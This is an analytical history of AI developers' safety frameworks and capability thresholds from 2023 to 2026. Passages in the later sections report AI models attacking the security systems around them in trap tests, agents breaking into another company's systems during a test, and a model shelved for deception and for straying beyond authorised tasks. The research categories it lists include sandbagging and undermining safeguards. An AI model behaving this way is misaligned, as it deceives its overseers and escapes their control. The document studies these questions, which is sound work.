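Anthropic modelled its policy loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded rules for handling dangerous biological material. It placed its own best model at level 2, where ordinary precautions were enough. A level 3 model would need much stronger security and misuse filters. Anthropic admitted the analogy was imperfect. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, but nobody had yet built a level 4 model. Anthropic therefore defined levels only up to 3 and promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model.

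A model could reach level 3 by making deliberate catastrophe much more likely, for example if terrorists or governments used it to create biological weapons (Anthropic, 2023). It could also reach level 3 by showing early signs of acquiring resources and copying itself to survive on its own.

Anthropic defined the second route, autonomy, far more precisely than the first, misuse. A model reached the autonomy threshold if it passed at least half of a set of computer tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. The sample tasks included writing a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines, and tampering with another company's model so that it insulted anyone who asked for its birthday. The misuse threshold had no such number and required only that access to the model "would substantially increase the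 risk" of catastrophe. Anthropic could safely watch a model attack a practice network, but nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack.

OpenAI (2023) graded four categories of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It described them as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. OpenAI wanted a fairly compact list and had grouped some risks together for efficiency. It called its levels speculative, said the list was almost certainly incomplete, and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

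Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the clearest explanation of how a developer chose these capabilities. The company identified the main paths by which a model could cause harm in each of four domains (autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research). It then worked out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow each path, which gave it seven thresholds. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the framework as preparation for risks beyond those of existing models.

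That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or in other ways. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) notes that the companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and that 17 Chinese developers made similar promises.

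### Why the companies chose similar dangers

Most companies settled on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, for a different reason in each case.

The developers thought that a lack of knowledge stopped most would-be biological attackers, and a chatbot can supply that knowledge. Google DeepMind argued that non-experts could not obtain or use many dangerous pathogens because they did not know how. Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment as well as knowledge. OpenAI made this distinction in 2023, when it noted that biological and chemical weapons had less onerous material requirements than nuclear weapons.

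In cybersecurity, the scarce resource is skilled labour. People with limited expertise can already attack poorly defended organisations, but a model that automated the work could attack many more at much lower cost.

Developers listed automated AI research as a dangerous capability because it could lead to the others. A model that speeds up research may help its owner build a second model with dangerous skills in biology or hacking, perhaps before anyone has prepared safeguards. Google DeepMind set one threshold at roughly tripling the pace of algorithmic progress and a higher one at automating the whole research process cheaply.

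These arguments are reasonable, but the companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach it independently. ARC Evals, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, advised Anthropic on its policy. Google DeepMind thanked the same group, by then renamed METR, and cited both rivals' policies. Mogee had asked whether experts agreed on the 1991 technology lists because they were right or because they followed the same fashion, and the same doubt applies here. The companies also favoured dangers they could test for, which would leave out a serious risk that nobody yet knew how to measure.

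### One threshold in three wordings

All three companies drew a line at helping someone without much expertise to do great harm, but they drew it in different places.

| Framework | How much help | Who receives it | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "substantially increase the risk" | Anyone, with terrorists and other non-state attackers the first concern | Any deliberate catastrophe |
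| OpenAI, 2023 ("High") | "meaningfully improved assistance" | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | "significantly enabling" | A non-expert | Known biological threats |

A model that helps a chemistry student make a known nerve agent would cross OpenAI's threshold. It would not cross Google DeepMind's, because the company was still testing for chemical risks outside its framework. It would cross Anthropic's only if it substantially raised the chance of an attack that kills thousands.

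The adverbs leave even more room for disagreement. Pistillo reports the criticism that reasonable observers could differ over what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance". The British government had recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. This resembles Bimber and Popper's requirement that a definition be reproducible, which none of the three wordings satisfies.

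### OpenAI's procedure of April 2025

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI replaced the idea of tripwires with a written procedure. It begins by asking whether a capability creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI took partly from Meta:

1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
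3. *Severe*: the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. *Net new*: without frontier AI, people could not already cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

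A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a "tracked category". The three tracked categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, staff write a threat model, the Safety Advisory Group approves it, and OpenAI sets two thresholds. A "High" model significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" model opens a new route with no ready precedent.

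OpenAI then runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and compares the results with scores fixed in advance. If the results are unclear, the group reviewing them can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work with volunteers or a review by outside specialists. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so the score alone doesn't decide the outcome. A model above OpenAI's score only needs further review, whereas a computer above the export limit needed a licence regardless of what officials thought of it.

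One OpenAI threshold does include a number directly related to the danger. Self-improvement becomes Critical if AI research produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would discover this too late. At four weeks per generation, three months of observation would allow about three new generations, and each could speed up the next. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a superhuman research agent. That agent would also be extremely powerful, so the objection is still reasonable.

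The 2025 version weakened OpenAI's biological and chemical thresholds in one respect, although Mowshowitz thought it had strengthened them. In 2023 a model was Critical if it enabled anyone, even without training, to create a known biological or chemical weapon. The 2025 definition of Critical covers only models that enable experts to create highly dangerous new threats and models that can carry out the whole process without human help. A model that could help a layperson create a known pathogen would now count as High, so OpenAI could keep developing it without the protections it requires at the Critical level.

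Capabilities that fail the five criteria but might still contribute to severe harm become "research categories", which have no thresholds. OpenAI named five:

- acting for long periods without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests
- surviving and replicating independently
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons as a risk category partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. Mowshowitz accepted that change but objected to demoting models' ability to replicate independently, because a new benchmark suggested that they could nearly do it already. He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped its explicit search for unknown unknowns. OpenAI now reviews its categories periodically and when it learns something significant, so it can add a danger only after that danger is known.

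### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025 and did not make it a research category. The 2023 version had rated a model High if its content could persuade people as effectively as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. After the change, OpenAI no longer had to test for either level before a release.

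OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company would instead handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and relying on its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued more fully that persuasion does not fit the criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems persuasion raises need a response from society as a whole.

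In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that it ignored people at particular risk, such as children and people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion was hard to test before release and less clear-cut than helping with a weapon or a cyberattack.

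Mowshowitz thought the fifth criterion was the only technical explanation for leaving persuasion out. A false belief is in principle reversible, so its harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. But he argued that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to reverse the damage, or even convince them that the model was not persuasive. This is a good objection to leaving out the Critical level, but a weaker one to leaving out milder cases, where journalists, courts and rival campaigns can respond.

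OpenAI did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed, which makes its decision hard to check. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. Two companies that wanted to catch the same kind of extreme risk had reached opposite conclusions within six months, so at least in this area, the list still depended on who compiled it.

### The clause about rivals

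OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions could achieve. To do this, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

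Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that the company based its decisions on competitive pressure, not safety.

The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival would not prevent such a race by itself. If the rival's filters stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could let the share its own filters stop drop from 95% to 51% and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk ought to rule out a drop that large, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

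Computer exporters made a similar argument in 2001, when they said there was no point in refusing to sell what foreign firms would soon sell anyway. OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect, because it applies only after a release has happened, while the exporters relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. But Congress had the authority to send auditors, who could expose the exporters' error, whereas OpenAI promised only to make the adjustment public.

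Other companies had similar provisions by mid-2025. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic stayed more cautious than the competitor and pressed for regulation. Google said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had been stricter in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' language models in judging how much risk its own added, saying it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It expected then to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

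### Other ways to set a threshold

Developers could have defined their limits by something other than what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with three alternatives.

| Type | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Amount of calculation used to train the model | A small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless |
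| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Omits how people will use it and how well society can respond |
| Outcome threshold | Whether the model makes a specified catastrophe possible | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | Nobody can yet estimate these reliably for AI |

A compute threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much calculation it will use. It resembles the old speed limit on exported computers and has a similar flaw. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of calculation, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The Forum recommends it only as a first filter, which is broadly how governments had already used it.

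Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are the most principled approach because they deal directly with the harm society cares about. They also let regulators express every danger in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid accidentally treating hacking risks more strictly than biological ones.

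The difficulty is the estimate. Suppose a government will accept at most 0.01 additional biological attacks a year because of a model. The expected number of additional attacks is

additional attacks = *N* × *u*

where *N* is the number of people who try each year and *u* is how much the model raises each person's chance of success. If ten people try, the model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to each person's chance. If only one tries, it may add a full point. A tenfold mistake about the number of attackers therefore moves the permitted uplift tenfold. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about attackers, so neither can make a sound estimate alone.

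Koessler and colleagues also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to estimate risk low, and that uncertainty makes low estimates easy to defend. Copying another industry's limit would not settle what risk is acceptable, because the limits they reviewed for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. They recommend that companies first choose an acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. That would at least force a company to state how much danger it thinks a "significant" improvement represents.

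Meta used outcome thresholds. It started with catastrophes it wanted to prevent, wrote scenarios that could lead to them, and tested whether its model would make any of those scenarios possible for the first time. This approach focuses on harm and avoids restricting a skill merely because someone could misuse it. But Meta compared its model with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. If two developers built equally dangerous models, the second to release could therefore conclude that its model made nothing new possible.

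### Agreement on helping non-experts

By May 2025, six AI developers had converged on one biological threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In slightly different words, all six base the threshold on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological weapons, compared with other resources.

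The remaining differences could change whether a model met a threshold. Anthropic considered attackers with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year. It compared models against the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI used the tools of 2021 and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. Amazon also required that a model enable a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, a harder condition to meet than OpenAI's, which required only that it help a novice create a known threat.

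The Forum acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant" and cautioned that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials. It therefore treated the threshold mainly as a signal to investigate further or add safeguards. The agreement gave companies a useful common question, but two of them could still test the same model and reach different conclusions.

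### Companies that set their own limits

The computer exporters of 2001 left a letter as evidence, but AI developers set their own thresholds and can choose lenient ones without writing to anyone. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decisions, and may act without the group's advice, although the board of directors can overrule the leadership. A decision made for commercial reasons might leave no public trace, so the absence of documented capture is even weaker evidence that none occurred than it was for the national technology reports.

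Some evidence suggests that the companies were not acting purely out of self-interest. Anthropic stressed in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting its policy unilaterally, and that the policy committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Even Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments, noted that nobody had strictly required it to update its framework. The companies also knew things that outsiders didn't, because they could test models before release and without filters, and could see how people used them afterwards.

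But the April 2025 changes fit the suspicion of capture at least as well as they fit the official explanation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that companies would drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion may have been sincere, but the removal also meant it could skip a test that might have delayed a release.

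No outside adviser could veto a threshold, and outsiders had the most influence where they supplied the tests. ARC Evals helped Anthropic write its autonomy tasks, and RAND researchers with a forthcoming study advised on protecting model weights. Anthropic also planned to settle its biological threat models with biosecurity specialists through a written report and a series of workshops. OpenAI drew on academics, independent experts, and the US government and its partners. The Forum consulted people from universities and government before it described the biological consensus.

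Much of this work stayed confidential, often for good reason. Anthropic did not publish its first detailed biological threat models because a precise account of what a novice lacks could help an attacker. It offered to share what it safely could with others who faced similar decisions. OpenAI reserved the right to redact its published test results to protect safety, but also to protect intellectual property, which is harder to justify to the public. The Pentagon faced a similar problem with the MCTL, because entries precise enough to be useful might have needed classification, though officials with a clearance could still have read a classified list. The AI companies credited their advisers but mostly did not say what each had recommended, so readers of the frameworks cannot tell which thresholds the experts proposed and which the companies chose against their advice.

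## What happened when models reached the thresholds, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, to Claude Opus 4. It had planned these stronger protections for models able to help people make chemical or biological weapons. They included filters on dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the protections because it could not rule this out.

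### Biology: safeguards without proof

Anthropic's own rules made that decision more likely. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Doubt is therefore enough to require the safeguards. Under the computer export limits of the 1990s, by contrast, a seller needed no licence until the machine's rating exceeded the limit.

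OpenAI took a similar step in June 2025, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. It announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls, as it recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

These thresholds seem to have changed what the companies did. Anthropic says its policy made it develop increasingly accurate filters, because it could not have met its own standard without them. This is the company's own account, but it is credible, since filters cost money and block some legitimate users, which gave Anthropic little commercial reason to build them.

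The evidence about biological risk did not become much clearer afterwards. By February 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, but a model that answers exam questions well may still be little help in a laboratory. Anthropic therefore could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. It supported a long laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous. It also found that such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive. The wording of the threshold remained usable, but the evidence went out of date almost as fast as the old computer-speed thresholds had.

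Hong and colleagues (2026) reported one such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

This is better evidence than any written test, and it counts against the idea that those models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But a trial of this size can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose using a model raised the success rate by half, from 20% to 30%. With 76 people in each group, the trial would fail to find a significant difference about seven times in ten. The result is also weak evidence about the stronger models that companies were selling by the time it appeared. Anthropic kept its protections and promised to maintain or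 improve them, which was reasonable on this evidence.

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card, the safety document a developer issues with a new model. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold, for novel weapons.

Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in May 2026. It now concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it in place of a world-class specialist to design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. There may be a few hundred such specialists. The team is compared with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that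 its tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. A realistic trial would be even harder to run for this threshold than for novices, because it would need scarce specialists and nobody could let them complete the task.

Crossing the higher threshold would also change less than its description suggests. Anthropic commits to extending its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advising policymakers on how to detect the most likely threats early. It thinks the danger calls for much stronger security, enough to resist well-resourced thieves, but it offers this only as a recommendation to the industry.

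### Cyberattacks: OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments.

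OpenAI then paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the company's framework. The slowdown may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

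The threshold did not cause the whole delay. OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, including Astra, for two weeks in response. The break-in and the Astra finding came within weeks of each other and called for many of the same controls, so outsiders cannot neatly separate their effects. One change clearly came from the threshold. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that from 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests.

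These measures used substantial computing power and delayed work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August, and the company did not restart its largest training run until 28 August.

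OpenAI's final determination on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), was that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

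This evidence is much stronger than any available in biology, where trials have to use harmless substitutes. Cyber thresholds may therefore be easier to apply consistently, even when they are worded as loosely ("many" systems, "hardened" targets) as the biological ones.

OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement, 25 days after it had first warned of the danger. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Because Astra still complied with some forbidden requests, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and on restricting access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, which a small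 group of testers would get first.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a crucial source of revenue. A Critical rating might therefore attract customers, even as it delayed the product. The judgement about safeguards mattered more to OpenAI commercially, because it decided whether the company could sell the model at all. OpenAI made that judgement itself, though it had promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities.

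Astra's cyber skills would not have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy, because the policy has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic had once listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment but, as GovAI noted, removed the reference in February 2026 without explaining why. Two companies with similar products and aims would thus have classified the same model differently, which is the problem Bimber and Popper's test of reproducibility was meant to expose.

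In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. None of OpenAI's capability thresholds prompted the decision. This suggests that a developer will sometimes hold back a model even when no threshold requires it, and that a list of dangerous abilities can miss behaviour that is also a reason to stop.

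### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which does not contain that commitment.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened its case. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, Anthropic had come to think that it could not build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

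Version 3.0 replaced the higher safety levels of the old policy with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report explains how a model might cause catastrophe, which tests and safeguards are relevant, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover publicly available models and some that only staff can use, including any that do fully autonomous research on a large scale. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims in its argument about misaligned models alone, and it includes Claude's review of the assessment.

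Unlike a fixed set of controls, a report can cover a danger that nobody foresaw when the policy was written. But it is a weaker constraint, because an outsider can check whether a company has installed a required control, while a company can nearly always write an argument that its product is safe enough. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the argument relies heavily on the point that competitors impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve it.

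Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Some of the goals have led to finished work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that an automated system could find ways around the company's biological and chemical filters at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic said this met its goal almost three months early, though it had set the goal and judged the result itself.

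The rewrite also changed how the policy deals with competitors. The earlier version required strict safeguards but let Anthropic relax them if a rival was careless, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and lists circumstances in which Anthropic will do more. Two of the new version's three commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

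- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it can.
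- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic said it was preparing for that situation, which is also when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and version 3.1, in April 2026, made clear that it was free to pause.

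Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights prevent it from sharing, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April, the Trust has had to approve the reviewers and has been able to request a review itself. These rules are stricter than the Pentagon's procedure for the MCTL, under which a reviewer's silence counted as agreement.

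Anthropic also tried outside review before it had to. In May 2026 the testing group METR (2026) examined the first Risk Report's conclusion about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support it. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about risk.

### Did Anthropic loosen its rules as they began to bind?

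Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, agrees with critics that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. According to GovAI, part of his defence is that a company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it means very costly safeguards or a halt, and the public then gets a misleading picture of the risk.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the new policy for GovAI, reacted badly at first and later gave it qualified support. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the old exception for careless competitors, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which was the option they preferred. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they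 warned that a broken pause commitment would have attracted far more attention than a report admitting to high risk, and that other companies might copy the looser terms without the extra disclosure.

The case against Anthropic is largely about timing. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. In May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 protections, it decided that those protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users who might get around the filters, and only slightly from the few employees capable of theft.

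The third change is the most suspicious. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

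The charge that Anthropic loosened its commitments as they began to constrain it is largely correct, although the evidence does not show that commercial pressure was the reason. Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation, since people read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, and revisions therefore tend to cluster around thresholds whatever the motive. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before it was obliged to make the formal case. But if the company were only learning from experience, its revisions should have tightened safeguard requirements about as often as they loosened them, and in these three cases they loosened them. The revisions that tightened its commitments mostly concerned disclosure and review. Anthropic kept the protections it already had but gave up its promise of stronger ones later.

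### AI research: a threshold met in advance

Karnofsky's argument about incentives soon faced a test, because Anthropic's models were approaching the one remaining threshold for AI research.

A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. "Double" here means two years' progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of *P* each year, the threshold is

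*P* × *P* = *P*²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so *P* is 9 and the threshold is 81. This standard is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic revised the definition twice in five months. In April 2026 it clarified that the definition referred to progress, not productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI had made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was supposed to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. The July change also removed one way a model might have met the threshold.

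In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from data in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

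METR could make this assessment because Anthropic had given it unusual access. Its staff worked for more than eleven weeks, from August to the end of October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

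METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that much of the public evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

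These figures make it plausible, but do not prove, that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which it regarded as an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold looked as if it had already been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

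Readers could not check the strongest evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is about safety as well as commerce, since the threshold is meant partly to guard against faster progress by competitors. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that the cuts had affected the supporting evidence. An independent group has seen the data, which did not happen for most of the judgements in this history, but the public still has to rely on that group's word.

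Anthropic first told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it told them in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) points out that in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that model had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because the filing relied on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

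A threshold that a company can meet based on the progress it expects can give an earlier warning than OpenAI's measure of self-improvement, which requires several months of very fast progress. But expectations are hard for outsiders to check. Allowing them to count also makes Anthropic's policy ambiguous, because the policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic meets the threshold only because of progress it expects, it could argue that no existing model triggers compulsory outside review or the commitments about competitors.

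Karnofsky's prediction was partly right. Anthropic declared a threshold met, nine months after it had made such a declaration less burdensome. But in August, when the new policy was already in force, it had given the public a more reassuring figure than its private analysis supported. The securities filing and METR's investigation may both have encouraged it to be more direct, because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors and METR's findings would have made a denial hard to defend.

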